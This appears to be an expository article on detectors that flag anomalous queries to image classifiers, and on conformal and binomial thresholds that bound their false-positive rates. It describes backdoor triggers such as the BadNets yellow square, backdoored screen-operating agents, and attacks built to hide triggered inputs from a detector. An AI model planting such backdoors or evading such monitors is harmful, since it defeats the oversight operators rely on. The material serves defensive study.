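# Statistical detection of anomalous queries to image classifiers, with guarantees on false positives

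## Background: anomalous queries and the hypothesis a detector tests

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Each image submitted to a deployed classifier is a query. The classifier returns a label for every query, even if no label on the list fits. It will label a photograph of something it was never trained on, or an image that someone has altered to produce a wrong answer. Researchers have therefore built detectors, programs that run alongside the classifier and flag queries that do not look like its normal traffic, so that the operator can refuse them or pass them to a person.

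Nearly all queries are ordinary, so a detector that flags ordinary images too often is useless in practice. Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee on this point, a proven upper bound on the probability of flagging an ordinary query. Many do not. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares published detectors, and STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, all four of them designed for image classifiers, appear in the comparison without such a bound. (For its own experiments the same paper gives every competing method a bound, simply by setting the threshold differently.)

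The running example is a network that sorts the traffic signs in images from a car's camera into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained such a network on 8,612 images of US signs. To get from pixels to a label, the network computes a long list of numbers at each layer. These intermediate results are its internal features. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those into more complex shapes. Many detectors use the late features instead of the pixels.

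### Three kinds of anomalous query

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, and its trigger is the change to an image that sets it off. Gu and colleagues planted one in the sign network. They superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on training images of stop signs, relabelled those images as speed-limit signs and trained the network on them together with clean images. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. They then photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found that some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their backdoored sign networks became active only when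 the trigger was present, which is one reason to look for attacks in the features.

Adversarial alteration needs no access to training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. On a stop sign, this could also be a sticker, with a pattern computed to fool a network that has no backdoor. A backdoor attacker can use any pattern, even a plain yellow square, because training has already taught the network to respond to it. However, according to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes physical attacks on sign recognition as potentially cheap, with effects as severe as hiding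 a critical sign from the car.

Out-of-distribution queries can occur without malice. For example, a car driven in Sweden may photograph information signs, for which a network trained on three classes of American sign has no label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) frames the general problem as predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) goes further and treats adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs as one detection problem.

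### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score is a number computed from the query, higher for more anomalous queries, and the detector flags a query when its score exceeds the threshold. Write x for the image, T(x) for whatever the detector extracts from it (the features, say), s for the scoring function and τ for the threshold. The rule is then:

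flag x if s(T(x)) > τ

Two probabilities describe how well a detector works. The false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a clean query, meaning one from the classifier's normal traffic with no trigger or hostile alteration. The target for this rate is α, often 1% or 5%. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the probability that the detector flags an anomalous query of a given kind. Each kind of anomaly has its own detection rate, so a detector can catch nearly every yellow square and still miss most Swedish signs. There is only one false-positive rate because, once the threshold is fixed, it depends only on the clean scores.

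Raising the threshold lowers both rates. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous query scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. It is the main metric in research on out-of-distribution detection. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that every paper they reviewed reported it.

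A high AUROC can badly mislead an operator. Suppose that of 1,000 clean sign images, 980 score below 4 and the other 20, taken at night in heavy rain, score between 8 and 10. Suppose also that every triggered image, a stop sign with a yellow square, scores exactly 5. A random triggered image then outscores a random clean one 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the detector may flag only 10 of the clean images, so the threshold must be above 8 and the detector misses every triggered image. If the operator allows a false-positive rate of 2%, the threshold can drop to 4.5, and the detector catches every triggered image.

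That example is contrived, but the same problem arises with smooth score distributions. If clean and anomalous scores both follow normal distributions of the same width and the AUROC is 0.95, the detector catches almost exactly half of anomalous queries at a 1% false-positive rate.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that scores an image by how unsure the classifier is about it after some small adjustments. The classifier was a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When the anomalies were photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the AUROC was 89.9%, but the detector missed 50.9% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. With images from another collection, LSUN, the AUROC was 97.9%, and the detector still missed 11.4% at the same false-positive rate.

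Some papers treat anomalies as the "positive" class and others treat clean images as positive, so the common metric "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" has two meanings. If anomalies are positive, it is the share of clean images the detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalies. If clean images are positive, it is the share of anomalies the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of clean images. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

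### What the defender has to work with

The guarantees on false positives come from a particular set-up, which *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes for backdoors. Its framework is called conformal backdoor detection. In this set-up, the defender has received a trained model from someone else and suspects that it may contain a backdoor. This is fairly common because training is expensive, and many users download a model or pay a contractor to train one.

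The attacker in this set-up controls the training and wants the model to give triggered images the attacker's label, while keeping its accuracy on clean images within a set distance of what an honestly trained model would achieve. A buyer who tests the model on held-out clean images would therefore see good accuracy and miss the attack. The yellow-square network, for example, scores 89.3% on such images.

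The defender can submit any image to the model and read the features it produces. For image networks, Xian and colleagues take the features from the pooling layer right after the last convolutional layer. The defender also has a calibration set of about 1,000 clean images, drawn independently from the same distribution as the clean training data. Xian and colleagues call this set validation data. The defender cannot change the model, has never seen the poisoned training data, and has no example of the attack.

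Other defences need more information. One line of research requires the training set, which contains both clean and triggered images, so that the poisoned images can be found and removed and a fresh model trained. Other detectors learn from known attacks. Raghuram and colleagues argue against relying on these because detectors tuned on known anomalies often generalise poorly to new ones, and most existing detectors fail against attackers who know how the defence works. Having no attack samples is a handicap, but it means the threshold does not depend on a guess about what the attacker will do.

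The source of 1,000 certainly clean images is less obvious. A defender who bought the model may not know exactly what the seller trained it on, and the guarantee depends heavily on the clean images.

### The null hypothesis

Xian and colleagues state the defender's decision as a hypothesis test. Let S be an image drawn from the clean distribution. Then:

H₀ (null hypothesis): T(query) has the same distribution as T(S).

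H₁ (alternative): T(query) does not have the same distribution as T(S).

The hypothesis concerns the process that produced the query, because a single image does not have a distribution. Under H₀, T's scores for images from that process have the same distribution as its scores for clean images. The detector has only one draw from this process. If that draw scores far above nearly all clean images, either H₀ is false or something improbable has happened. A false positive is a flag raised when H₀ is true, and α is the highest false positive rate the operator will allow.

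An operator would surely prefer to test whether a query carries a trigger, but that requires the distribution of triggered images, which the defender does not have. In the invented example above, clean images scored below 4 or between 8 and 10, and triggered images scored 5. Someone who knew the attack could flag every score between 4.5 and 5.5 and catch every triggered image with no false positives among the thousand. Without that knowledge, the defender has no reason to single out scores around 5. The same rule would also miss a different attack whose triggered images score 3.

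By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two known distributions compares how probable the query is under each. Here the distribution of backdoor data is unknown, so one of the two probabilities is missing. Xian and colleagues note that without an assumption about this distribution, nobody can prove anything about the detection rate. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result, an impossibility theorem for detectors that must work against every attack.

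The defender has clean images and can control how often the detector flags them. The defender can also try to raise the detection rate by choosing a good score, but can only measure it afterwards on whatever attacks are available. Xian and colleagues therefore aim to maximize the detection rate while keeping the false-positive rate at or below α.

### Four awkward queries

The definition looks harmless until one applies it to particular images.

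An image of a stop sign half buried in snow is rare but legitimate. It belongs to the clean distribution, so flagging it is a false positive. The guarantee limits the false-positive rate across all clean queries, but not for each kind of query. If snowy signs make up 0.5% of clean traffic, a detector can flag every one of them, which would mostly affect drivers in snowy regions, and still have an overall false-positive rate under 1%.

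Suppose a child sticks a yellow note on a stop sign. Whether H₀ holds depends on how common such notes are on ordinary streets, not on the child's motive. If notes appear on signs at some steady rate, and at the same rate in the calibration set, the query has the clean distribution and a flag is a false positive. If ordinary queries contain no such notes, the query falls under H₁ and the flag is correct, even though nobody has attacked the classifier. I suspect most operators would want the flag in both cases. On a backdoored network, the child's note triggers the backdoor just as an attacker's would, and even on Gu and colleagues' network without a backdoor, the yellow square cut average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

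A harder case arises when the car maker changes supplier and the new camera's lens renders red slightly orange. The signs are still ordinary, but if the colour shift alters the features, every query from the new camera falls under H₁. The detector may flag a third of these queries, and by definition none of those flags is a false positive, because the bound covers only queries that have the same distribution as the calibration images. The operator will still call them false alarms, with good reason. Researchers have not settled on one convention. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that some set-ups, though not all, count familiar classes in an unfamiliar representation as out-of-distribution. The practical remedy is to collect clean images with the new camera and set the threshold again.

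In the last case, which is the one an attacker wants, a triggered image has features that look clean. H₀ is a statement about T(query), so the pixels matter only through their effect on T. If the attack leaves the distribution of T unchanged, H₀ is true of a triggered image, and the detector flags it no more often than it flags a clean image.

Pichler and colleagues construct a small example of this type of attack. Their data are points in a plane with labels +1 and −1. The detector multiplies each training point by its label and projects the result onto a fixed direction. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the projected values follow the clean distribution, a normal curve with mean μ. The attacker knows the direction. Flipping a point's label reverses the sign of its projected value, which moves the mean from μ to −μ. The attacker then shifts the point so that its projected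 value rises by 2μ, which restores the mean to μ. The attacker can still move points at right angles to the detector's direction, and does so to change the trained classifier's boundary between the classes. With 150 points, half of them tampered with, the test returned a p-value of 0.24, which is far too high to flag the data as suspicious.

That detector examines a training set rather than a single query, but the lesson applies to any fixed T. How close real attacks come to this ideal must be measured. Xian and colleagues tested three attacks that aim to hide triggered images among clean ones in feature space. On German traffic signs, their own score reached an AUROC of 0.99 against Adaptive Blend, 0.87 against Adaptive Patch and 0.71 against TaCT, compared with 0.99 against a plain patch attack. Hiding in feature space appears to help some attackers considerably, though the score still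 detected all three attacks better than chance.

### One formulation for models, queries and unfamiliar images

The literature treats backdoored models, backdoored queries and out-of-distribution images as separate problems, with separate methods and benchmarks. Pichler and colleagues describe all three in one framework. A detector receives the trained model, some additional clean samples and one query. It does not observe two binary variables: j is 1 if the model's training data contained a backdoor and 0 if not, and i is 1 if the query comes from the anomalous distribution and 0 if it is clean. A target function t(j, i) gives the correct output. Together, t and the combinations of j and i that can occur define a detection problem. Pichler and colleagues tabulate t for all three problems, with a dash marking each combination that a problem leaves out.

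| Training data | Query | Is the model backdoored? | Is the query backdoored? | Is the query out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (j = 0) | clean (i = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| clean (j = 0) | anomalous (i = 1) | – | – | 1 |
| backdoored (j = 1) | clean (i = 0) | 1 | 0 | – |
| backdoored (j = 1) | anomalous (i = 1) | – | 1 | – |

For the model problem, t equals j. The query carries no information of interest, so it can be another clean sample. For the other two problems, t equals i, and they differ only in the state of the model. Detecting a backdoored query assumes that the model might have a backdoor, while detecting an out-of-distribution query assumes an honest model. Adversarially altered queries have no separate column, but they fit the last column if we take the anomalous distribution to be the distribution of the altered images.

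Pichler and colleagues leave out the case of an honest model and a triggered query because they consider it unrealistic. The example of the child's yellow note suggests that it is realistic, at least for triggers that appear by chance, and an operator with an honest model would need a policy for it.

Pichler and colleagues' measure of success is also stricter than a bound on false positives. They count a detector as successful if its overall probability of error, including both missed anomalies and false flags, stays below a limit for every permitted pair of clean and anomalous distributions. A detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero, so it satisfies Xian and colleagues' constraint, but it fails Pichler and colleagues' criterion when anomalies are common enough. An impossibility theorem about overall error is therefore compatible with a working guarantee on false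 positives.

False positives can occur only where the table has a zero. In the model column, the only zero is for an honest model, and a false positive there means discarding a good network. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models and omit how often they flag honest ones. The column for backdoored queries has two zeros, one for each state of the model, and the defender does not know which row applies. The defender can bound false positives without knowing this, because they run the calibration images through the same model that will answer the queries and set the threshold from the resulting scores.

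## How a threshold acquires a bound on false positives

A detector's score has no natural scale, so a threshold that suits one model may be badly wrong for another. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) reports that, at the same confidence threshold of 0.5, one public fire detector missed 17.3% of the images showing fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. Ranks are easier to interpret, because a query that scores higher than 990 of 1,000 clean images run through the same model is unusual whatever the units of the score.

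### Ranking a query among clean images

Suppose the operator of the sign classifier has 19 clean images and computes a score for each. In increasing order, the scores are 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8, 4.1, 4.6 and 5.2. A query arrives and scores 4.0. Three clean images score higher, so the query ranks fourth from the top among 20 images, itself included. Its conformal p-value is 4/20, or 0.20. For a calibration set of n images the formula is:

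p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(T(x))) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula with the inequality reversed, because its scores are low for anomalous data.

The detector flags a query when p is at most α. With 19 clean images and α = 5%, the only p-value small enough is 1/20, so the detector flags only queries that score above 5.2, the highest score among the clean images.

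A clean query's score comes from the same process as the 19 calibration scores, and the order in which the scores arrived doesn't affect their values. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable, which means their joint distribution is the same in any order. Each of the 20 scores is therefore equally likely to be the highest. The clean query's score is the highest with probability 1/20, so the false-positive rate is exactly 5%.

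The argument is the same for any n. If there are no ties, a clean query is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to n + 1, so its p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down to a whole number:

P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the p-value counts the query itself, and without it the bound fails. With ten calibration images, a query that outscored all of them would get a p-value of 0/10 and be flagged at any α. A clean query outscores all ten with probability 1/11, or about 9.1%.

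The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the clean distribution or the quality of the score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes the same point about prediction intervals, whose guarantee rests on the same ranking argument and holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly. A detector that scored each image with a random number would satisfy the bound, but it would flag attacks at the same rate as clean queries. Satisfying the bound therefore doesn't show that a detector is useful.

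Tied scores make the detector less likely to flag a query, because the formula counts a tie against flagging. In the experiments in *IDEA*, the SCALE-UP detector's score takes only a few distinct values, and they tied at the threshold. The detector therefore never raised an alarm, so it had no false positives but also missed every anomalous query.

The size of the calibration set limits how small a p-value can be. With 18 images the smallest is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a detector with a 5% target can never flag anything. A 1% target needs at least 99 images.

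### An average over calibration sets

In practice the operator computes the threshold once. Let k be α(n + 1) rounded down. The threshold is the k-th largest calibration score, because a query has p ≤ α exactly when its score exceeds that value. For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, k is 50.

The probability in the proof is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the query. The guarantee is therefore marginal, meaning that it bounds the false-positive rate averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. But an operator draws only one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for a year. If the images in that set happen to have unusually low anomaly scores, the threshold will be too low for every query.

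The false-positive rate of a threshold varies between calibration sets, with a known distribution. If scores are continuous, the share of all clean queries that would score higher than a random calibration image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A threshold at the k-th largest of n calibration scores therefore has a false-positive rate equal to the k-th smallest of n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1).

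With 19 calibration images and k = 1, the false-positive rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across calibration sets. It exceeds 10%, twice the planned rate, for 13.5% of them. With 1,000 images and k = 50, the mean is 5.0% and the standard deviation is 0.7 points. The rate still exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets, but it exceeds 6% for only about 8%.

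In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found the same thing in a simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean sample. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

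The true false positive rate varies more between calibration sets, relative to its mean, when the target is small, because fewer calibration scores determine the threshold. According to Bates and colleagues, with n calibration images and a target of α, the rate's standard deviation is roughly 1/√(nα) times its mean. For 1,000 images, that is about 14% of the mean at a 5% target and 32% at a 1% target. Even with 1,600 images, a detector with a 1% target has a true rate above 1.5% for about 3% of calibration sets.

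In *IDEA*, a recent example, each query to the detector is one step of a screen-operating agent, consisting of a screenshot and an instruction. The experimenters randomly split their clean steps 20 times. For each split, they set the final threshold on 246 to 359 calibration steps, with a 1% target, and counted alarms on separate test steps. Pooled over the 20 splits, the false-positive rate was between 0.6% and 0.8%, depending on which attack the agent had been trained with. In the worst split it was 2.3%, or 7 alarms on 298 clean steps. *IDEA* describes the guarantee as "marginal over draws, not per draw", meaning that it bounds the average rate over random draws of the calibration set, and the rate for a single draw can exceed the target.

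Both figures are about what the theory predicts. With 246 to 359 calibration steps, k is only 2 or 3, and rounding it down brings the expected rate to between 0.67% and 1.0%. The true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of roughly half a percentage point. The 2.3% also includes chance variation in the test steps. A detector with a true rate of exactly 1% would raise seven or more alarms on 298 clean steps about 3% of the time. The worst split is therefore weak evidence that any one threshold had a true rate that high, but an unlucky operator might see a similar rate.

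Sandireddy found a similar pattern when bounding missed fires instead of false alarms. This bound needs only calibration images that show fire or smoke. Over 200 random splits, the average miss rate was at or just below the target in all 18 combinations of detector, scoring rule and target. The miss rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so it could exceed the target on a single split.

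### A bound for the calibration set in hand

An operator with one calibration set would prefer a statement about that set. Write FPR for the true false-positive rate of the threshold it produces. A calibration-conditional guarantee has the form:

P(FPR ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here is over the draw of the calibration set, and δ is the chance, often 5%, that the operator draws a set for which the bound fails. With δ at 5%, if many operators followed the same procedure with their own images, at least 95% of them would have a false-positive rate at or below α for as long as their traffic stayed the same, and the rest would have no way of knowing that their rate was higher.

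Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves guarantees of this form for conformal methods and shows how to derive them from older results on tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Vovk calls the property training conditional validity, and *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes it as a PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The calibration-conditional bounds here are stronger than the marginal bound, but they require scores drawn independently from one distribution, whereas the marginal bound requires only exchangeable scores.

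Conformal backdoor detection, the framework of Xian and colleagues, offers a guarantee of this kind. Let F(t) be the share of all clean queries that score at or below t, and let F̂(t) be the same share among the n calibration images. The operator knows F̂ but not F. The threshold λ is the score at which:

F̂(λ) = 1 − α + ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The safety margin ε raises the threshold. Without it, this rule would flag a share α of the calibration images. By Theorem 1 of Xian and colleagues, the false-positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ if calibration images and clean queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the scores remain independent and continuous, and α is greater than ε.

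The proof is short and rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. This says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F̂(t) and F(t) differ by at most ε at every t simultaneously. "At every t" matters because the operator chooses λ by looking at the calibration scores, and a bound for one threshold fixed in advance would not cover that choice. When the inequality holds:

1. The detector flags a clean query when its score exceeds λ, so the false-positive rate is 1 − F(λ).
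2. F(λ) is at least F̂(λ) − ε.
3. F̂(λ) − ε equals 1 − α + ε − ε, which is 1 − α.
4. The false-positive rate is therefore at most α.

The margin ε makes the threshold much stricter than the target requires. With Xian and colleagues' default of 1,000 calibration images and δ = 5%, ε is 0.043, so the theorem applies only to targets above 4.3%. At α = 5%, only 0.7% of the calibration scores, or 7 of 1,000, may lie above the threshold. Such a threshold has an average false-positive rate of 0.8%, less than a sixth of the 5% the operator was willing to accept, and it misses many anomalous queries that a threshold with a 5% rate would detect.

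The DKW inequality is loose here because it uses the same margin everywhere. The share of 1,000 images that falls below a given score has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points near the median but 0.7 near the top 5%. The margin has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where no operator would put a threshold. The inequality also covers errors in both directions, although only a threshold that is too low causes excess false positives. Vovk proves a one-sided bound from Hoeffding's inequality, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). This bound allows 10 scores above the threshold instead of 7, though Vovk still describes it as "somewhat crude".

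Xian and colleagues also measured false-positive rates for ten attacks on each of two image data sets, and report that the rates consistently match the theoretical upper bound. These results are limited evidence for the theorem, because each plotted point is a mean of ten runs, while the theorem concerns individual calibration sets. The plots' axes also run from 0 to 1, so a gap of four percentage points at a 5% target would be hard to see.

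### Counting instead of bounding

For targets below 4.3%, Xian and colleagues' algorithm sets the threshold to the highest calibration score. Theorem 1 no longer applies, but the operator is still well protected against excess false positives. This threshold's false-positive rate exceeds α only if none of the n calibration images scored in the top fraction α of clean queries. Each image falls outside that fraction with probability 1 − α, so all n do with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 1,000 images and α = 1%, that probability is about 0.00004.

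The same reasoning works for any threshold. If the threshold is the k-th largest calibration score, the false-positive rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than k calibration images fell in the top α. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. Hence:

P(FPR > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1)

The operator picks the largest k for which the right-hand side is at most δ. Tong and colleagues use this rule in what they call an umbrella algorithm, because it works with any method that produces a score. Vovk gives an equivalent condition as the precise version of the Hoeffding bound. The probability is exact when scores are continuous and an upper bound when they can tie.

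For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 5%, the threshold is the 39th largest score. The table compares this rule with the other two. The last column gives each rule's detection rate at its average false-positive rate, using the earlier example of normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.95.

| Rule (n = 1,000, α = 5%, δ = 5%) | Calibration scores above the threshold | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Detection rate in the example |
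|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value, marginal | 49 | 5.0% | about 48% | 75% |
| Exact binomial | 38 | 3.9% | about 4% | 71% |
| DKW (Xian and colleagues) | 7 | 0.8% | under one in a trillion | 47% |

In this example, moving from the marginal to the calibration-conditional guarantee lowers detection by four percentage points with the binomial rule and by 28 with the DKW rule. Both rules give the same guarantee at δ = 5%, and the binomial rule needs no additional assumptions, so there is no good reason to use the DKW rule for a single threshold at a target chosen in advance. An operator who wants a chance of failure far below 5% can choose a smaller δ.

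An operator can also use the binomial calculation to check a threshold set by someone else, such as the detector's supplier. The operator runs 1,000 fresh clean images through the detector and counts the flags. If 38 are flagged, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below 5%. Vovk notes that the conformal bound closely resembles this older way of bounding an error rate from held-out data.

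### How many clean images are enough

The highest calibration score is the most cautious threshold that these rules can choose. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if this threshold cannot meet the guarantee, no lower calibration score can. The minimum sample size therefore follows from (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Theorem 1 needs n > ln(2/δ) / (2α²), and the marginal guarantee needs n ≥ 1/α − 1. At δ = 5% the minimum numbers of clean images are:

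| Target α | Marginal guarantee | Exact binomial rule | DKW rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 185 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

(Tong and colleagues list 45 images for α = 10% with δ = 5%, and 29 for α = 5% with δ = 10%. Their own formula gives the two numbers the other way round.)

For a small target α, the binomial rule needs about 3/α images, while the number needed under the DKW rule grows with 1/α². Cutting the target by a factor of ten therefore requires ten times as many images under the binomial rule and a hundred times as many under the DKW rule. At a 1% target, someone could check the images for the binomial rule by hand in an afternoon, but the DKW rule would require a substantial labelling project. The smaller calibration splits in *IDEA* have 246 steps, just short of the 299 needed for a calibration-conditional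 bound at 1%.

An operator should use more images than these minimums, because a larger sample allows a lower threshold, which lets the detector catch more attacks. With 299 images, the threshold is the highest score and the average false-positive rate is 0.33%, a third of what the operator would accept. With 1,000 images, the binomial rule sets the threshold at the 5th largest score, for an average rate of 0.5%. With 10,000, it is the 84th largest, for an average of 0.84%. The guarantee is no safer with more images, since δ stays at 5%.

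### Valid at every threshold at once

The binomial rule's guarantee holds for one target false positive rate, chosen in advance. An operator might instead switch from 5% to 2% after getting too many alarms, or pick whichever target gives a convenient threshold on the calibration scores. The guarantee for each target has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is larger. The same problem arises when an operator uses p-values to measure how unusual each query is, or tests many queries together with a procedure that compares p-values to several thresholds.

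Bates and colleagues solve this by adjusting the p-values. Their calibration-conditional p-values, written p̃ here, satisfy:

P( P(p̃ ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for all t between 0 and 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over a new clean query, and the outer one is over the calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-positive rate is at most t for every flagging level t, including one the operator chooses after looking at the calibration scores.

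Bates and colleagues start from the ordinary conformal p-values, which can only be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on. Flagging every query with a p-value of at most i/(n + 1) gives a true false-positive rate equal to the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, as before. They find increasing limits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n rates are below their respective limits. They then replace the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

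Many sets of limits are valid, and the choice matters most for small p-values, since only those lead to flags. The DKW inequality gives one set, which adds the same margin to every p-value. A generalised form of the Simes inequality, a result from multiple testing, gives another, which adds much less to small p-values. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the smallest ordinary p-value, about 0.001, becomes 0.0046 with the Simes limits and about 0.04 with the DKW limits. (Bates and colleagues print "> 0.1" for the DKW figure, but their formula gives 0.04.) An ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038 with the Simes limits.

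At a 5% target with the same n and δ, the test using Simes-adjusted p-values flags a query only if its score exceeds the 33rd largest calibration score, while the binomial rule for a single threshold would use the 41st. In the normal example, being able to change the target later lowers the detection rate from 72% to 69%, which is a modest loss.

With the version of the Simes limits that Bates and colleagues use, a 5% target gives an effective rate of at most 3.75%, however many calibration images the operator collects. A second set of limits, based on a large-sample approximation, comes closer to 5% as n grows but is not exactly valid for finite n. Bates and colleagues therefore combine the two, taking the lower limit at each p-value and using simulation to adjust the approximate limits until the combined set holds with probability 1 − δ. The adjustment takes a few seconds on a personal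 computer for 10,000 calibration points.

They tested these combined limits with δ = 10% on seven standard outlier-detection data sets, none of them made of images. The detector tested many items together, with a target of at most 20% for the false discovery rate, the share of flags that fell on normal items. The average detection rate on credit card fraud fell from 67.9% with ordinary p-values to 61.1% with adjusted ones. It fell from 41.7% to 9.6% on a data set of handwritten digits, but only from 98.1% to 98.0% on the Shuttle data set, where the outliers are easy to find. The adjustment helped when the random split of the data was unlucky. At the 90th percentile across splits, the false discovery rate on the digits was 26.6% with ordinary p-values and 17.3% with adjusted ones. On credit card fraud, it was 22.8% and 20.2%.

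## The assumptions behind the bound, one at a time

The false-positive bounds so far all rest on the same argument, which has five premises:

1. The calibration images are clean.
2. Future clean queries come from the same distribution as the calibration images.
3. The operator fixed the score before using the calibration images.
4. No two scores are equal.
5. The operator wants to limit the average rate over all clean queries.

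Premises 1 to 3 make a clean query's score exchangeable with the calibration scores. With premise 4, every rank is equally likely, and the bound follows. The proof does not use premise 5, but a correct bound may be of little use if that premise is false. Nothing in a detector's output shows that a premise has failed, so the operator needs to know how each one can fail and how much damage that does.

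### Premise 1: the calibration images are clean

An operator who buys 1,000 "clean" photographs of traffic signs may receive some with yellow squares on them. These anomalous images tend to score high, so they raise the threshold, and the detector usually flags fewer clean queries than the operator allowed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) reports experiments in which contamination usually lowered the detection rate and did not raise the false-positive rate.

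Suppose the target false-positive rate is 5%, so the threshold is the 50th largest of 1,000 calibration scores. Suppose also that every triggered image scores higher than every clean one. If 30 of the calibration images carry triggers, the threshold is the 20th largest of the 970 clean scores, and the average false-positive rate is 2.1%. The detector still catches this attack but will miss more of the subtler attacks. If 100 carry triggers, the threshold falls in the middle of the triggered scores, and the detector misses half of all triggered queries. The cautious DKW rule, which uses the 8th largest score, would miss 92% of them.

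Contamination can also raise the false-positive rate, but only slightly. Adding images to a set never lowers its 50th largest score, so the threshold is at least as high as it would be with the clean images alone. With 900 clean images and 100 anomalous ones of any kind, the average false-positive rate is at most 50/901, or about 5.5%.

Cleaning the calibration set by deleting everything the detector flags is risky, because it also deletes rare but legitimate images such as the snowy stop sign. If all 1,000 images were clean and the operator deleted the 50 with the highest scores, the new 5% threshold would be the 97th largest of the original scores, and the average false-positive rate would be 9.7%. Bashari and colleagues study a safer method for an operator who can get only a few images labelled, perhaps 50. A person labels the images the detector finds most suspicious, and the operator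 removes only the confirmed anomalies. All the clean images stay in the set, so contamination can still raise the false-positive rate only slightly. However, a person who would recognise a yellow square may not notice a trigger designed to be invisible.

### Premise 2: clean queries keep the same distribution

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A score above the threshold is one such event, so if the scores of clean queries have shifted by a total-variation distance d since calibration, the false-positive rate is at most α + d.

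A shift can bring the false positive rate very close to this limit. Suppose a tenth of the cars get a new camera, and every image from it scores above the threshold. At a 5% target, the detector flags 5% of the images from the old cameras and all of those from the new ones, for an overall rate of 14.5%, against a bound of 15%.

A shift in the images affects the false-positive rate only if it shifts the scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the fact that computing scores from data cannot increase the total-variation distance between two distributions, and can greatly reduce it. For example, two cameras with different sensors may produce very different pixel values, but if the network's features are nearly the same, the false-positive rate will hardly change.

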